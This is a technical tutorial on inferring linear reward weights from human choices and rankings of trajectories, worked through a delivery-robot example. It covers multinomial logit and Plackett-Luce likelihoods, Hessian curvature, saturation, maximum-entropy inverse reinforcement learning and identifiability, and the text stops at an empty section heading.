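# Learning reward functions from choices among several trajectories: identifiability and conditioning in multinomial logit and Plackett-Luce models

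## Trajectories, features and models of choice among several alternatives

Reward learning from comparisons is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants a machine to do. The person looks at several examples of the machine's behaviour and picks the best one or ranks them all. A statistical model then turns many such answers into a reward function, which gives each piece of behaviour a number, higher for better. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, needs such a function, but writing one by hand often goes badly. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) gives the usual reasons: many goals are hard to formalize, and a program that optimizes a rough approximation can end up doing something its designer did not want. Comparisons help because recognizing good behaviour is easier than defining it.

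### From a trajectory to a number

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. For a delivery robot, it might be every position and motor command between the depot and the customer's door. To score trajectories, a designer first chooses d measurable quantities, called features, such as the metres covered and the energy used. The feature vector φ contains their values for a single step. Adding φ over all the steps gives the trajectory features Φ, a vector with d entries however long the trajectory lasts.

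*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares this summed encoding with one that concatenates the per-step vectors and so needs d entries for every step. The sum is far more compact, but it discards timing. Two routes with the same total distance and energy have the same Φ even if one climbs steeply early and the other late, so no reward that depends only on Φ can distinguish them.

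A linear reward r = w·Φ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The designer knows the features, and the weight vector w is the only unknown. Because a feature can be any function of behaviour, the main restriction is the choice of features rather than linearity. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that for a language model the feature map φ usually comes from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed. If the person cares about something that no feature tracks, that concern can only appear as noise in the data or as a distortion of the other features' estimated weights.

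The K trajectories that appear together in one question form a comparison set. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) describes robots that learn a linear reward for a user's tastes by having the user pick one trajectory from each set. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık et al., 2021) uses full rankings instead. Its running example is a robot that puts a banana on one of three shelves.

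### The delivery example

In this example, a delivery robot's routes have two features, distance and energy, both measured relative to a standard route. The standard route has Φ = (0, 0), and a route with Φ = (1, 1) is one unit longer and uses one unit more energy. There are two comparison sets of three trajectories each. People see each set 300 times and pick one trajectory each time, which gives 600 picks.

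| Set | Trajectory | Φ = (distance, energy) | Reward if w = (−0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | standard route | (0, 0) | 0 |
| A | short detour | (1, 1) | −1 |
| A | long detour | (2, 2) | −2 |
| B | standard route | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | longer but flatter | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 |
| B | shorter but steeper | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0 |

The weights in the last column are trial values for the arithmetic below and count distance and energy equally against a route. In set A the two features increase by equal amounts, so the rewards depend on the weights only through the sum w₁ + w₂. The rewards in set B depend only on the difference w₁ − w₂, because one feature increases as the other decreases by the same amount. These changes are also smaller, a tenth of a unit compared with one or two units in set A.

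### One pick: the multinomial logit model

People don't always pick the trajectory with the highest reward. If they did, all 300 picks in set A would go to the standard route. The standard model assumes that a person compares noisy rewards Uᵢ = rᵢ + εᵢ and picks the trajectory with the largest Uᵢ. The noise terms εᵢ are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the probability of a value at or below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

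The choice probabilities follow from these assumptions by a short calculation. Let aⱼ = exp(rⱼ) for each trajectory j in the set, and let S be the sum of the aⱼ.

1. Suppose trajectory i has noisy reward x. A rival j falls below x with probability exp(−aⱼe^(−x)). The noise terms are independent, so the chance that every rival falls below x is the product of these factors.
2. The probability density of Uᵢ at x is aᵢe^(−x) · exp(−aᵢe^(−x)).
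3. Multiplying the two puts all K exponents into one sum and gives aᵢe^(−x) · exp(−Se^(−x)).
4. Trajectory i can win at any value of x, so integrate over x. With the substitution t = e^(−x) the integral becomes ∫ aᵢ exp(−St) dt from 0 to infinity, which equals aᵢ/S.

The result is the multinomial logit model, which economists also call conditional logit:

P(pick i) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + … + exp(r(K))], with rᵢ = w·Φᵢ.

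With the trial weights, the exponentials of the rewards in set A are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, which sum to 1.503. The standard route is chosen with probability 0.665, the short detour with 0.245 and the long detour with 0.090. In 300 showings, they should be chosen about 200, 73 and 27 times. In set B all three rewards are equal, so each trajectory should be chosen about 100 times.

Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* obtains the same formula differently. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with a common scale is itself Gumbel, centred on the logarithm of the summed exponentials. Choosing trajectory i from K trajectories therefore amounts to comparing it with the best of the rest. The difference between two such variables follows the logistic distribution, so the probability of choosing trajectory i follows an S-shaped curve for any K.

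Bierlaire gives the variance of the Gumbel noise as π²/(6µ²), where µ is a scale parameter that multiplies every reward in the choice formula. Choices therefore identify only the product µw, not µ and w separately. The usual convention sets µ = 1, which measures reward in units where the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28. A large fitted weight can thus mean that the person cares a lot about a feature or that the person answers very consistently. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) notes that the model approaches error-free choice as µ grows without limit.

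Logit models assume Gumbel rather than normal noise mostly because the integral for the choice probabilities then has a closed form. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, also recount a psychological explanation from Thompson and Singh (1967). If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution tends to the normal, whereas if it is the maximum of many stimuli, common cases lead to the Gumbel. For pairs, which distribution is used hardly matters in practice, since Hamilton and colleagues report that models with normal and with logistic curves usually fit very similarly. According to *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), McFadden also proved the link in the other direction, that the logit formula implies extreme-value noise, the family that includes the Gumbel.

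### A ranking: the Plackett-Luce model

A ranking contains more than a single pick, and the Plackett-Luce model builds it out of picks. The person chooses the best trajectory from the whole set by the multinomial logit formula, sets it aside, chooses the best of what remains by the same formula, and goes on until one is left. The probability of the ranking is the product of the stage probabilities. If r(1) is the reward of the trajectory in first place, r(2) of the one in second place and so on, the factor for stage k is

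exp r(k) / [exp r(k) + exp r(k+1) + … + exp r(K)].

The last factor is always 1, because the final trajectory has no rivals left.

Suppose someone ranks set A as standard route, short detour, long detour. The standard route is chosen first with probability 1/1.503 = 0.665. Two trajectories remain, with exponentials 0.368 and 0.135, and the short detour is chosen next with probability 0.368/0.503 = 0.731. The ranking therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The probabilities of the other five rankings are calculated in the same way.

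| Ranking, best first | First stage | Second stage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard, short, long | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| standard, long, short | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| short, standard, long | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| short, long, standard | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| long, standard, short | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |
| long, short, standard | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |

The Plackett-Luce model can hold even if a person does not rank trajectories in stages. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1977 result of Yellott that adding independent Gumbel noise once to each reward and sorting the noisy values gives an order that follows the Plackett-Luce distribution exactly. Rankings therefore have the same distribution whether a person forms one noisy impression of each trajectory or starts afresh at every stage.

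With K = 2 only the first stage matters, and the formula becomes

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))].

This is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of pairwise comparison. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) works through the same reduction for a robot's single actions. Bradley-Terry probabilities can also be recovered from the probabilities of longer rankings. The three rows of the table in which the standard route comes before the short detour sum to 0.486 + 0.179 + 0.066 = 0.731, which is exactly the probability that the standard route would win if the two appeared alone.

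### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The table agrees with the two-way contest because, in the multinomial logit model, the odds between two alternatives do not depend on which others are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It holds because the denominator cancels when one trajectory's probability is divided by another's, leaving odds of exp(rᵢ − rⱼ). If the long detour is removed from set A, the probability of the standard route rises from 0.665 to 0.731 and that of the short detour from 0.245 to 0.269, but the odds between them stay at 2.72 to 1.

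R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, showed in 1959 that the property is equivalent to the model. Suppose no alternative has zero chance of being chosen and the odds between any two are the same in every set that contains both. Then each alternative has a positive strength, and its chance of being chosen from any set is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. Hamilton and colleagues give a short proof that uses each alternative's probability in the full collection as its strength. Because the odds are constant, these strengths give the right proportions in every smaller set. The strengths are unique up to a common factor, so their logarithms, the rewards here, are unique up to a common added constant.

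The assumption that the logarithms are linear in Φ does not follow from Luce's result, and it can fail even when the odds are constant. The odds may also not be constant, most obviously when one alternative nearly duplicates another.

### Where the models came from

Ernst Zermelo published the pairwise model in 1929 to rate chess players from tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and Luce supplied the axiom for larger sets in 1959. Daniel McFadden brought the model into economics with *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974. Multinomial logit formulas already existed, but according to the Royal Swedish Academy, his contribution was to derive the formula from a population of people who each maximize their own utility. Plackett published his paper on rankings in 1975.

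Luce and McFadden use the same formula but interpret its randomness differently. In the psychological tradition, a single person's choice is inherently random. In McFadden's version, each person chooses deterministically, and the randomness represents what the analyst cannot observe about them. The difference matters in the delivery example. If one customer gives all 300 answers to set A, the noise is that customer's inconsistency. If 300 customers give one answer each, the noise also includes their disagreements, and w does not describe any particular customer.

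Comparisons of trajectories came to reinforcement learning later. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) builds on earlier trajectory queries by Wilson and colleagues and trains agents from human comparisons of pairs of short behaviour segments. Fang and colleagues describe how the same pairwise formula now underlies reward models for language models, where the alternatives are two responses to one prompt. The linear version is also still used. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model to differences in accumulated features when the robot has only a probability distribution over the true state. Katkuri and colleagues replace the human with a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text together, which ranks three to five camera frames of a robot arm at a time. Their reward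 need not be linear, but they use the ranking formula above.

### The shape of the feature data

How much we can learn about w from a set of comparisons depends on how the trajectory features are spread out. Each trajectory can be plotted as a point, with distance on one axis and energy on the other. The covariance matrix summarizes the spread of these points. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the two features, and its off-diagonal entry is their covariance, which is positive when the features tend to rise together.

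An ellipse that follows the shape of the cloud has a long axis and a short axis at right angles. The axes lie along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The eigenvalue for each axis is the variance of the cloud along it, so the length of the axis grows with the square root of the eigenvalue. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. If the cloud collapses onto a line, the matrix has rank one, since the cloud has no width in the other direction. The condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. It is 1 for a circle, large for a long thin ellipse, and infinite for a line.

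Choices depend only on where trajectories lie relative to the others in their comparison set. Adding the same vector to all three trajectories in set B, so that they lie near (50, 50) instead of (0, 0), changes their rewards by the same amount, which cancels from the choice formula. For choice data we therefore replace the covariance of the raw points with the within-set covariance, which is calculated from each trajectory's deviation from the mean of its own set and then averaged over sets.

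In set A the mean is (1, 1) and the deviations are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each feature has variance 2/3, and so does the covariance between them. The eigenvalues are 4/3 along the direction (1, 1), where distance and energy rise together, and 0 along (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls. Set B is the reverse, with eigenvalue 0 along (1, 1) and about 0.0133 along (1, −1). Both sets appear equally often, so the average gives them equal weight:

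- variance of each feature: 0.3367
- covariance between the features: 0.3300
- eigenvalue along (1, 1): 0.6667
- eigenvalue along (1, −1): 0.0067
- condition number κ: 100

The matrix has full rank, but its ellipse is ten times as long as it is wide, and the correlation between distance and energy is 0.98. Changing units does not make the ellipse rounder. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* rescales each summed feature by its range, which is sensible when one feature is in metres and another in joules. In the delivery example, both features already have the same range, so κ stays at 100 after rescaling. The ellipse is thin because of the routes in the two sets, and these routes also make the curvature of the likelihood, the function that the fit maximizes, uneven across directions.

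## The likelihood, its gradient and its curvature

Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the weights w that make the recorded answers most probable. The probabilities of independent answers multiply, so we take logarithms to turn the product into a sum, and reverse the sign so that the best fit is a minimum. The result is the negative log-likelihood, or loss. Its shape affects how precisely the answers determine w and how quickly w can be fitted.

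### The loss for picks and for rankings

Suppose a person picks trajectory i from a comparison set. Minus the logarithm of the logit formula is the loss for that answer:

ℓ(w) = log Σⱼ exp(w·Φⱼ) − w·Φᵢ,

where the sum runs over all K trajectories in the set. The full loss L(w) adds these terms over all answers. In the delivery example with zero weights, each trajectory has probability 1/3, so every answer contributes log 3 = 1.099 and the 600 picks contribute 659. Suppose the picks in set A split 200, 73 and 27 and those in set B split evenly, about as the trial weights (−0.5, −0.5) predict. At the trial weights the loss is then 579, and the whole improvement comes from set A.

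A ranking contributes one such term per stage, and each term's sum covers only the trajectories that remain at that stage. For the ranking that puts the standard route first, the short detour second and the long detour third, the two stages contribute 0.408 and 0.313. Their total, 0.721, is the negative logarithm of 0.486, the ranking's probability in the earlier table.

Model names in the literature can be misleading. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses the name Plackett-Luce for its model of language-model data, in which each prompt has K responses and a label for the one that experts prefer. Because the label records only the winner, the likelihood is multinomial logit.

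### The gradient

The gradient is the vector of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Differentiating the logarithm of the summed exponentials gives an average of the Φⱼ, with the choice probabilities pⱼ as weights. Differentiating w·Φᵢ gives Φᵢ. The gradient for one answer is therefore

∇ℓ(w) = Σⱼ pⱼΦⱼ − Φᵢ = Φ̄(w) − Φᵢ,

the expected features under the model minus the features of the chosen trajectory. For a ranking, the gradient is the sum of these differences over the stages.

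At zero weights, the expected features in set A are (1, 1) per answer, or (300, 300) over 300 answers. The features of the 300 chosen routes add up to (127, 127). The gradient is the difference, (173, 173), so the loss falls as both weights decrease. At the trial weights, the expected total is (127.4, 127.4) and the gradient is almost zero. Set B contributes nothing at either point, because both the picks and the predictions are evenly split.

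At the minimum of the loss, the expected and actual feature totals agree. Once the comparison sets are fixed, individual choices affect the loss only through the total features of the chosen trajectories, and quite different choices can have the same total. If set A had split 190, 93 and 17, the total would still be (127, 127), so the loss would be the same at every w and the fitted weights would be identical. Those counts match the predicted 200, 73 and 27 noticeably worse than the actual counts do. An analyst has to compare predicted and actual counts separately to notice the problem.

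### The Hessian

The second derivatives of the loss form a d × d matrix, the Hessian H(w). For a direction v of unit length, v·H(w)v is the curvature of the loss along v. In the gradient, Φᵢ is constant and only the probabilities vary with w. The logit formula gives ∇pⱼ = pⱼ(Φⱼ − Φ̄), so the Hessian is Σⱼ pⱼΦⱼ(Φⱼ − Φ̄)ᵀ. The deviations Φⱼ − Φ̄ have a weighted average of zero, which allows us to subtract Φ̄ from the first factor as well:

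H(w) = Σⱼ pⱼ (Φⱼ − Φ̄)(Φⱼ − Φ̄)ᵀ.

This is the covariance of the features within the set, with the choice probabilities as weights. The same matrix has a second form that uses only differences between trajectories:

H(w) = Σ pⱼpₖ (Φⱼ − Φₖ)(Φⱼ − Φₖ)ᵀ, summed over the pairs j < k.

To check this, expand both expressions. In each one, ΦⱼΦⱼᵀ has the coefficient pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and ΦⱼΦₖᵀ has the coefficient −pⱼpₖ.

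Zhu and colleagues derive the pairwise form for rankings. Their sum counts every pair twice, once in each order, so it needs a factor of ½. Their appendix includes the factor, but the information matrix in their theorem on asymptotic variance omits it. Standard errors computed from the theorem as printed would be too small by a factor of √2.

For single picks, the Hessian H does not depend on which trajectory i was chosen. McFadden (1976) notes this in *Quantal Choice Analysis* and adds that it makes efficient computer programs possible. It also means that H equals its expected value, the information matrix. *Online Assortment and Price Optimization Under Contextual Choice Models* (2025) uses this equality.

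For rankings, the curvature depends on the observed order, because the first choice determines which trajectories remain for the second. With the trial weights, the first stage of a ranking of set A has curvature 0.85 along (1, 1). The second stage adds 0.39 if the standard route or the long detour came first, but 0.84 if the short detour came first, because the two remaining routes are then further apart. The information matrix for rankings therefore averages the curvature over the possible orders.

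### Convexity and the constant null space

Adding the pairwise form over all answers gives the curvature of the full loss along any direction v:

v·H(w)v = Σ pⱼpₖ [v·(Φⱼ − Φₖ)]²,

where the sum now runs over every pair in every answer's comparison set. Every term is a positive number times a square, so the curvature is never negative and the loss is convex. A convex function has no false valleys: any local minimum is also a global one. Rankings inherit the property because their loss is a sum of convex stage terms.

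Bierlaire credits this result to McFadden's 1974 paper and states it as global concavity of the log-likelihood, under "relatively weak conditions", when utility is linear in the parameters. McFadden's 1976 survey describes the log-likelihood as strictly concave, which would mean that the loss has positive curvature in every direction. This does not always hold. With set A alone, the loss is flat along (1, −1). Convexity also does not guarantee that the loss has a minimum at any finite w.

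The flat directions are the same at every w, and the proof is short:

1. Because H(w) is symmetric and no curvature is negative, H(w)v = 0 exactly when v·H(w)v = 0.
2. The exponential function is always positive, so every product pⱼpₖ is positive at every finite w.
3. A sum of nonnegative terms is zero only if each term is zero. The curvature along v is therefore zero exactly when v·Φⱼ = v·Φₖ for every two trajectories in the same comparison set.
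4. This condition does not contain w. The directions with zero curvature, which make up the null space of H, are therefore the same everywhere.

Adding a multiple of such a v to the weights w does not change any reward gap within a set, or any choice probability. The loss is therefore constant along the whole line through w in direction v, which makes v a null direction. The curvature is positive along every other direction at every w.

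Rankings of the same sets have the same null directions, whatever orders people give. The first stage already includes every pair in the set, and later stages only repeat some of those pairs.

Let each row of D be the feature difference of one pair, and let W be the diagonal matrix of the products pⱼpₖ. Then H = DᵀWD, and only W changes with the weights. The null directions of H therefore depend only on D, and a designer can look for them before collecting any answers by calculating the Hessian at w = 0. *Fast Estimation of Multinomial Logit Models* (2014), which describes the R package mnlogit, similarly factors its Hessian into a fixed design matrix and a matrix of weights.

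### Curvature in the delivery example

At zero weights, all three trajectories in each set are equally likely, so the total Hessian for the 600 answers is 600 times the within-set covariance:

H(0) = [ 202  198 ; 198  202 ],

with eigenvalues 400 along (1, 1) and 4 along (1, −1). If the minimum were at zero, moving the weights by 0.1 along (1, 1) would raise the loss by about 2, while the same move along (1, −1) would raise it by only 0.02. The 600 answers are far more informative about the sum of the two weights than about their difference.

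### Saturation

The curvature can be positive but very small. For a pair of trajectories, it is p(1 − p) times the squared feature difference, where p is the probability that the better trajectory is chosen. With a reward gap of 0, p(1 − p) is 0.25. With a gap of 5, the better trajectory is chosen 99.3% of the time and p(1 − p) falls to 0.0066, about 38 times less, an effect called saturation. When the answer is already almost certain, a larger gap hardly changes its probability, so the answer gives little information about the size of the weights.

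Longer trajectories tend to widen the gaps because rewards add up over steps. If one route is slightly better at every step, its advantage grows in proportion to the length. The feature difference grows too, and the curvature depends on its square, so some extra length can help at first. The table shows the net effect for a pair that differs in a single feature with weight 1.

| Feature difference = reward gap | p(1 − p) | Curvature |
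|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 |

For large gaps p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, which soon outweighs the growth of the square.

Zhu and colleagues bound saturation by limiting the length of the weight vector to B and the size of the features at each step to L. Over H steps the reward gap is then at most 2HLB, and p(1 − p) is at least 1/(2 + exp(2HLB) + exp(−2HLB)). The bound printed in their lemma on trajectories omits exp(2HLB). That must be a slip, because the printed value always exceeds 1/4, the largest value p(1 − p) can take. With LB = 0.1, the corrected lower bound is 0.105 for 10 steps and 0.000045 for 50. These are worst cases, and most pairs of trajectories will be closer in reward. Theorems of this kind restrict the weights because otherwise the curvature has no positive lower bound that holds at every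 w, even when there are no null directions.

In the delivery example, saturation affects the two directions very differently.

| Weights | Reward gap between neighbours in set A | Eigenvalue along (1, 1) | Eigenvalue along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 400 | 4 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 255 | 4 |
| (−2.5, −2.5) | 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

The rewards in set B are equal in all three rows, so its curvature stays at 4. In set A, stronger preferences make the standard route almost certain to be chosen, and by the last row nearly all the information about w₁ + w₂ is gone. The condition number falls from 100 to about 1 only because the data have become as uninformative about the sum as they already were about the difference. Such a fall would normally count as an improvement, so the condition number needs to be read together with the eigenvalues.

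In larger sets, when one trajectory dominates, the choice also gives little information about how the others compare. If three trajectories have rewards 5, 0 and 0, the product pⱼpₖ for the two weaker ones is only 0.000044. In a full ranking, the dominant trajectory usually ranks first, and the second stage compares only the other two. Each then has probability 0.5, so their product is 0.25.

### Demonstrations as picks from all feasible trajectories

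Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's demonstrations rather than from their answers to questions. Its best-known probabilistic form uses the loss derived above, with a much larger comparison set.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead consider all probability distributions over trajectories whose average features match the demonstrations, and choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most random one. They maximize −Σ P log P subject to the constraints that the probabilities sum to 1 and the expected features match the demonstrated average. With Lagrange multipliers w for the features and ν for the sum, setting the derivative with respect to each trajectory's probability to zero gives −log P − 1 + w·Φ + ν = 0. Hence P is proportional to exp(w·Φ), and the reward weights are the multipliers of the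 feature constraints.

If transitions are deterministic, this is the multinomial logit model. The alternatives are all feasible trajectories from the starting state, and each demonstration is one choice among them. Ziebart and colleagues give the gradient of the log-likelihood as demonstrated features minus expected features, which is the gradient above with its sign reversed. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still presents the method in this form, with linear features and gradient ascent.

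The practical difference is the size of the set. With two options at each of 50 steps there are about 10¹⁵ trajectories, too many to list. Ziebart and colleagues instead make two passes through the states. The backward pass adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the continuations from each state, which gives the probability of each action there. The forward pass uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state, and from these Φ̄(w).

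*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) explains why choices made one step at a time can be equivalent to a single logit choice among whole paths. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the backward sum at state s. An action with reward r that leads from s to s′ has probability exp(r + V(s′) − V(s)). The probability of a path is the product of these step probabilities, in which the intermediate V terms cancel. With V = 0 at the destination, the product is exp(total reward − V(start)), the logit formula for the whole path. The argument requires that travellers reach the destination with probability one and that no loop is attractive enough to make the backward sum infinite.

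Some step-by-step models lack this property. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first step. The maximum-entropy model gives each route probability 1/3. A model that applies the logit formula at each junction to the reward of the best continuation gives the separate route probability 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each.

The comparison used about 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The most likely path under the maximum-entropy model matched 78.8% of the actual route distance on average, against 77.3% for the junction model. This gain is small, but the average log probability of the observed paths also rose from −7.91 to −6.85, making a typical path almost three times as probable.

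For the taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues restricted the comparison set from all feasible paths to a smaller fixed class of reasonably good ones. The loss stays convex, but the analyst must now assume which paths belong in the set. Tran and colleagues warn that generated sets of routes can lead to inconsistent estimates unless the analyst accounts for how the routes were sampled. Explicit comparisons largely avoid this problem because the analyst knows which trajectories the person saw.

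The equivalence fails when actions have random outcomes. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the general model as exp(w·Φ) times the trajectory's probability under the environment's dynamics. If an action leads to a reward of 2 or 0 with equal chance, the formula assigns probability 0.88 to the good outcome given that action, as though the person had some control over the outcome. Ziebart and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour, and they state convexity only for deterministic transitions. Tran and colleagues distinguish it from the maximum causal entropy model, which applies the logit formula to actions according to their expected future value and does not change the outcome probabilities.

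The maximum-entropy principle selects a unique distribution over trajectories, but several weight vectors can produce the same distribution. For example, if every feasible trajectory has 50 steps and one feature equals 1 at each step, that feature adds the same amount to every trajectory's reward. Its weight cancels from every probability, so no number of demonstrations can determine it. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also states that the maximum-entropy approach leads to a unique reward parameter and so resolves the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, which is too strong.

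## Which reward weights the comparisons can determine

Weights are identifiable when any two different weight vectors give different choice probabilities on at least one comparison set in the design. This depends only on the comparison sets. If the weights are not identifiable, two reward functions with different optimal behaviour can fit the observed choices equally well, no matter how many choices are collected.

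### The rank condition

As before, each row of the matrix D is the feature difference Φᵢ − Φⱼ of two trajectories from the same comparison set. The weights are identifiable exactly when D has rank d, the number of features. The proof uses the log odds:

1. Within a set, the log odds between trajectories i and j are w·(Φᵢ − Φⱼ). The choice probabilities determine these log odds, and the log odds determine the probabilities.
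2. Two weight vectors w and w′ therefore give the same probabilities on every set exactly when (w − w′)·(Φᵢ − Φⱼ) = 0 for every row, that is, when D(w − w′) = 0.
3. If D has rank d, only the zero vector satisfies this equation, so w = w′. If the rank is lower, some nonzero v satisfies Dv = 0, and no answers can distinguish w + v from w.

For any direction v, the within-set covariance gives the variance of v·Φ inside each set, averaged over sets. This average is zero only if v·Φ is constant in every set, which again means Dv = 0. So D has rank d exactly when the within-set covariance is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are above zero). Zhu and colleagues build their covariance matrix from pairwise differences. Their matrix equals 2K/(K−1) times the within-set covariance for sets of K trajectories, so the same condition applies.

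A set of K trajectories gives at most K − 1 independent rows, because the differences from one reference trajectory generate all the others. A design therefore needs at least d/(K − 1) different sets, and repeating a set never raises the rank. In the delivery example, the three routes in each set lie on a line, so each set gives only one independent row: (1, 1) from set A and (0.1, −0.1) from set B. Together these rows have rank 2, which is just enough to determine the two weights.

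*Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) proves the condition for single picks, full rankings and anything in between. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) proves it for pairs even when people judge each pair on its own subset of the features, provided that the differences include only those features.

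Variation in every feature does not guarantee that the choices determine the weights. Zhao and colleagues give a counterexample to an earlier published condition of this kind. Two customers with incomes 0.5 and 1 choose between two cars. The first car has price 0.6 and mileage 0.2, and the second has price 1 and mileage 0.5. A car's reward is the customer's income times the weighted sum of price and mileage. The cars differ by (−0.4, −0.3), so the weights (−1, 8/3) and (1, 0) both give reward gaps of −0.2 for one customer and −0.4 for the other. Both weight vectors also make the same predictions for any new customer choosing between these two cars, but under the first, richer customers have a stronger preference for a low price, and under the second, they have a stronger preference for a high price.

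### Why the pooled covariance misleads

Suppose the delivery data also contain a third feature, rain, which is 0 for every route in set A and 1 for every route in set B. Rain varies across the data as much as a binary feature can, but nobody chose between a wet route and a dry one. The pooled covariance, calculated from all six entries around their common mean, does not show that this comparison is missing.

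| Direction | Pooled variance | Within-set variance |
|---|---|---|
| distance and energy rise together | 1.167 | 0.667 |
| distance rises as energy falls | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| rain | 0.25 | 0 |

Choices depend only on the variance within sets, but the pooled matrix also includes the variance of the set means. It is therefore positive definite, and it makes the data look more informative about rain than about the difference between the distance and energy weights. A standard collinearity check on the pooled features would find no problem with this design, even though the choices do not constrain the weight on rain.

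The pooled covariance gives the right answer when every set is an independent random draw from one pool of trajectories, because the expected within-set covariance is then (K−1)/K times the pooled one. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves that, for pairs drawn this way, a wrong reward raises the average loss by at least a constant times the variance of its error in total reward over the pool. Most designs do not meet this condition, because the trajectories in one question usually share a task, a starting point or a prompt.

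Rain can still enter the reward through an interaction with distance. The product of rain and distance varies within any set that people see in the rain, which makes it possible to test whether people dislike distance more in wet weather. The two existing sets supply only two independent differences, too few for three weights, but showing both sets in both kinds of weather would be enough. Zhao and colleagues prove a general rule for such products when everyone chooses from the same alternatives. Both the context features across contexts and the differences between alternatives must have full rank.

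### Common null directions

A feature that depends only on the start state has its own null direction when all the trajectories in each question start in the same state. For example, if every route leaves the depot with the same battery charge, the charge adds the same amount to every reward. The same is true of features of a language model's prompt. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to questions whose alternatives have different start states. Such questions would provide information about the feature's weight, but people would have to judge the situation as well as the behaviour.

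Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, consider the effect of adding a constant c to the reward at every step when the comparisons are between segments, which are short pieces of trajectories. If both segments have the same length, the constant cancels from the choice probability, but it can still reverse the best behaviour. An agent that receives −1 per step hurries to its goal to end the episode, while one that receives +1 avoids the goal for as long as it can. Knox and colleagues found that the standard model did catastrophically badly in grid worlds with episodes of varying length unless they added a stopgap, with both synthetic and human preferences. They suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often force all episodes to have the same length.

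Comparing segments of different lengths would make the step count an ordinary feature that researchers could test with the data. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reduces the problem by adding certain segment pairs, with labels that the standard model generates from the true reward. Researchers can produce these labels only in an experiment where they already know that reward.

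The problem in set A is exact linear dependence, since distance equals energy on all three routes. This often happens when a designer includes redundant features. If the features are time on roads, time on footpaths and total time, the third is the sum of the other two, so weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) give the same rewards as (w₁ + w₃, w₂ + w₃, 0). Choices also fail to determine the weights when a weighted sum of the features is constant within each set. If every trajectory has exactly 50 steps, each on a road or a footpath, the two step counts add up to 50, so raising both weights equally changes no choice probability, even though each feature varies.

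When the terms in a reward are strongly but not perfectly correlated, their weights are identifiable but hard to learn. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this difficulty in simulated route choices based on the Shanghai road network.

Potential-based shaping is harder to spot because it changes the reward of individual steps. A potential Ψ gives each state a number, and shaping adds Ψ(next state) − Ψ(current state) to each step's reward. Designers use it to give a learning program earlier feedback, for example by rewarding a robot for getting closer to the customer. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves Ψ(end) − Ψ(start). If every route in a set runs from the depot to the customer, a "progress" feature has the same total on every route,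 however roundabout, so choices among them can't determine its weight. Clips that stop midway can help determine it because they end at different distances from the customer.

Many reinforcement learning problems also multiply rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. The shaping term is then γΨ(next state) − Ψ(current state), and its discounted total over T steps is γ^T Ψ(end) − Ψ(start). Routes of different durations still get the same total if the potential is zero at the destination, as is conventional for terminal states.

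### Noise level and the size of the weights

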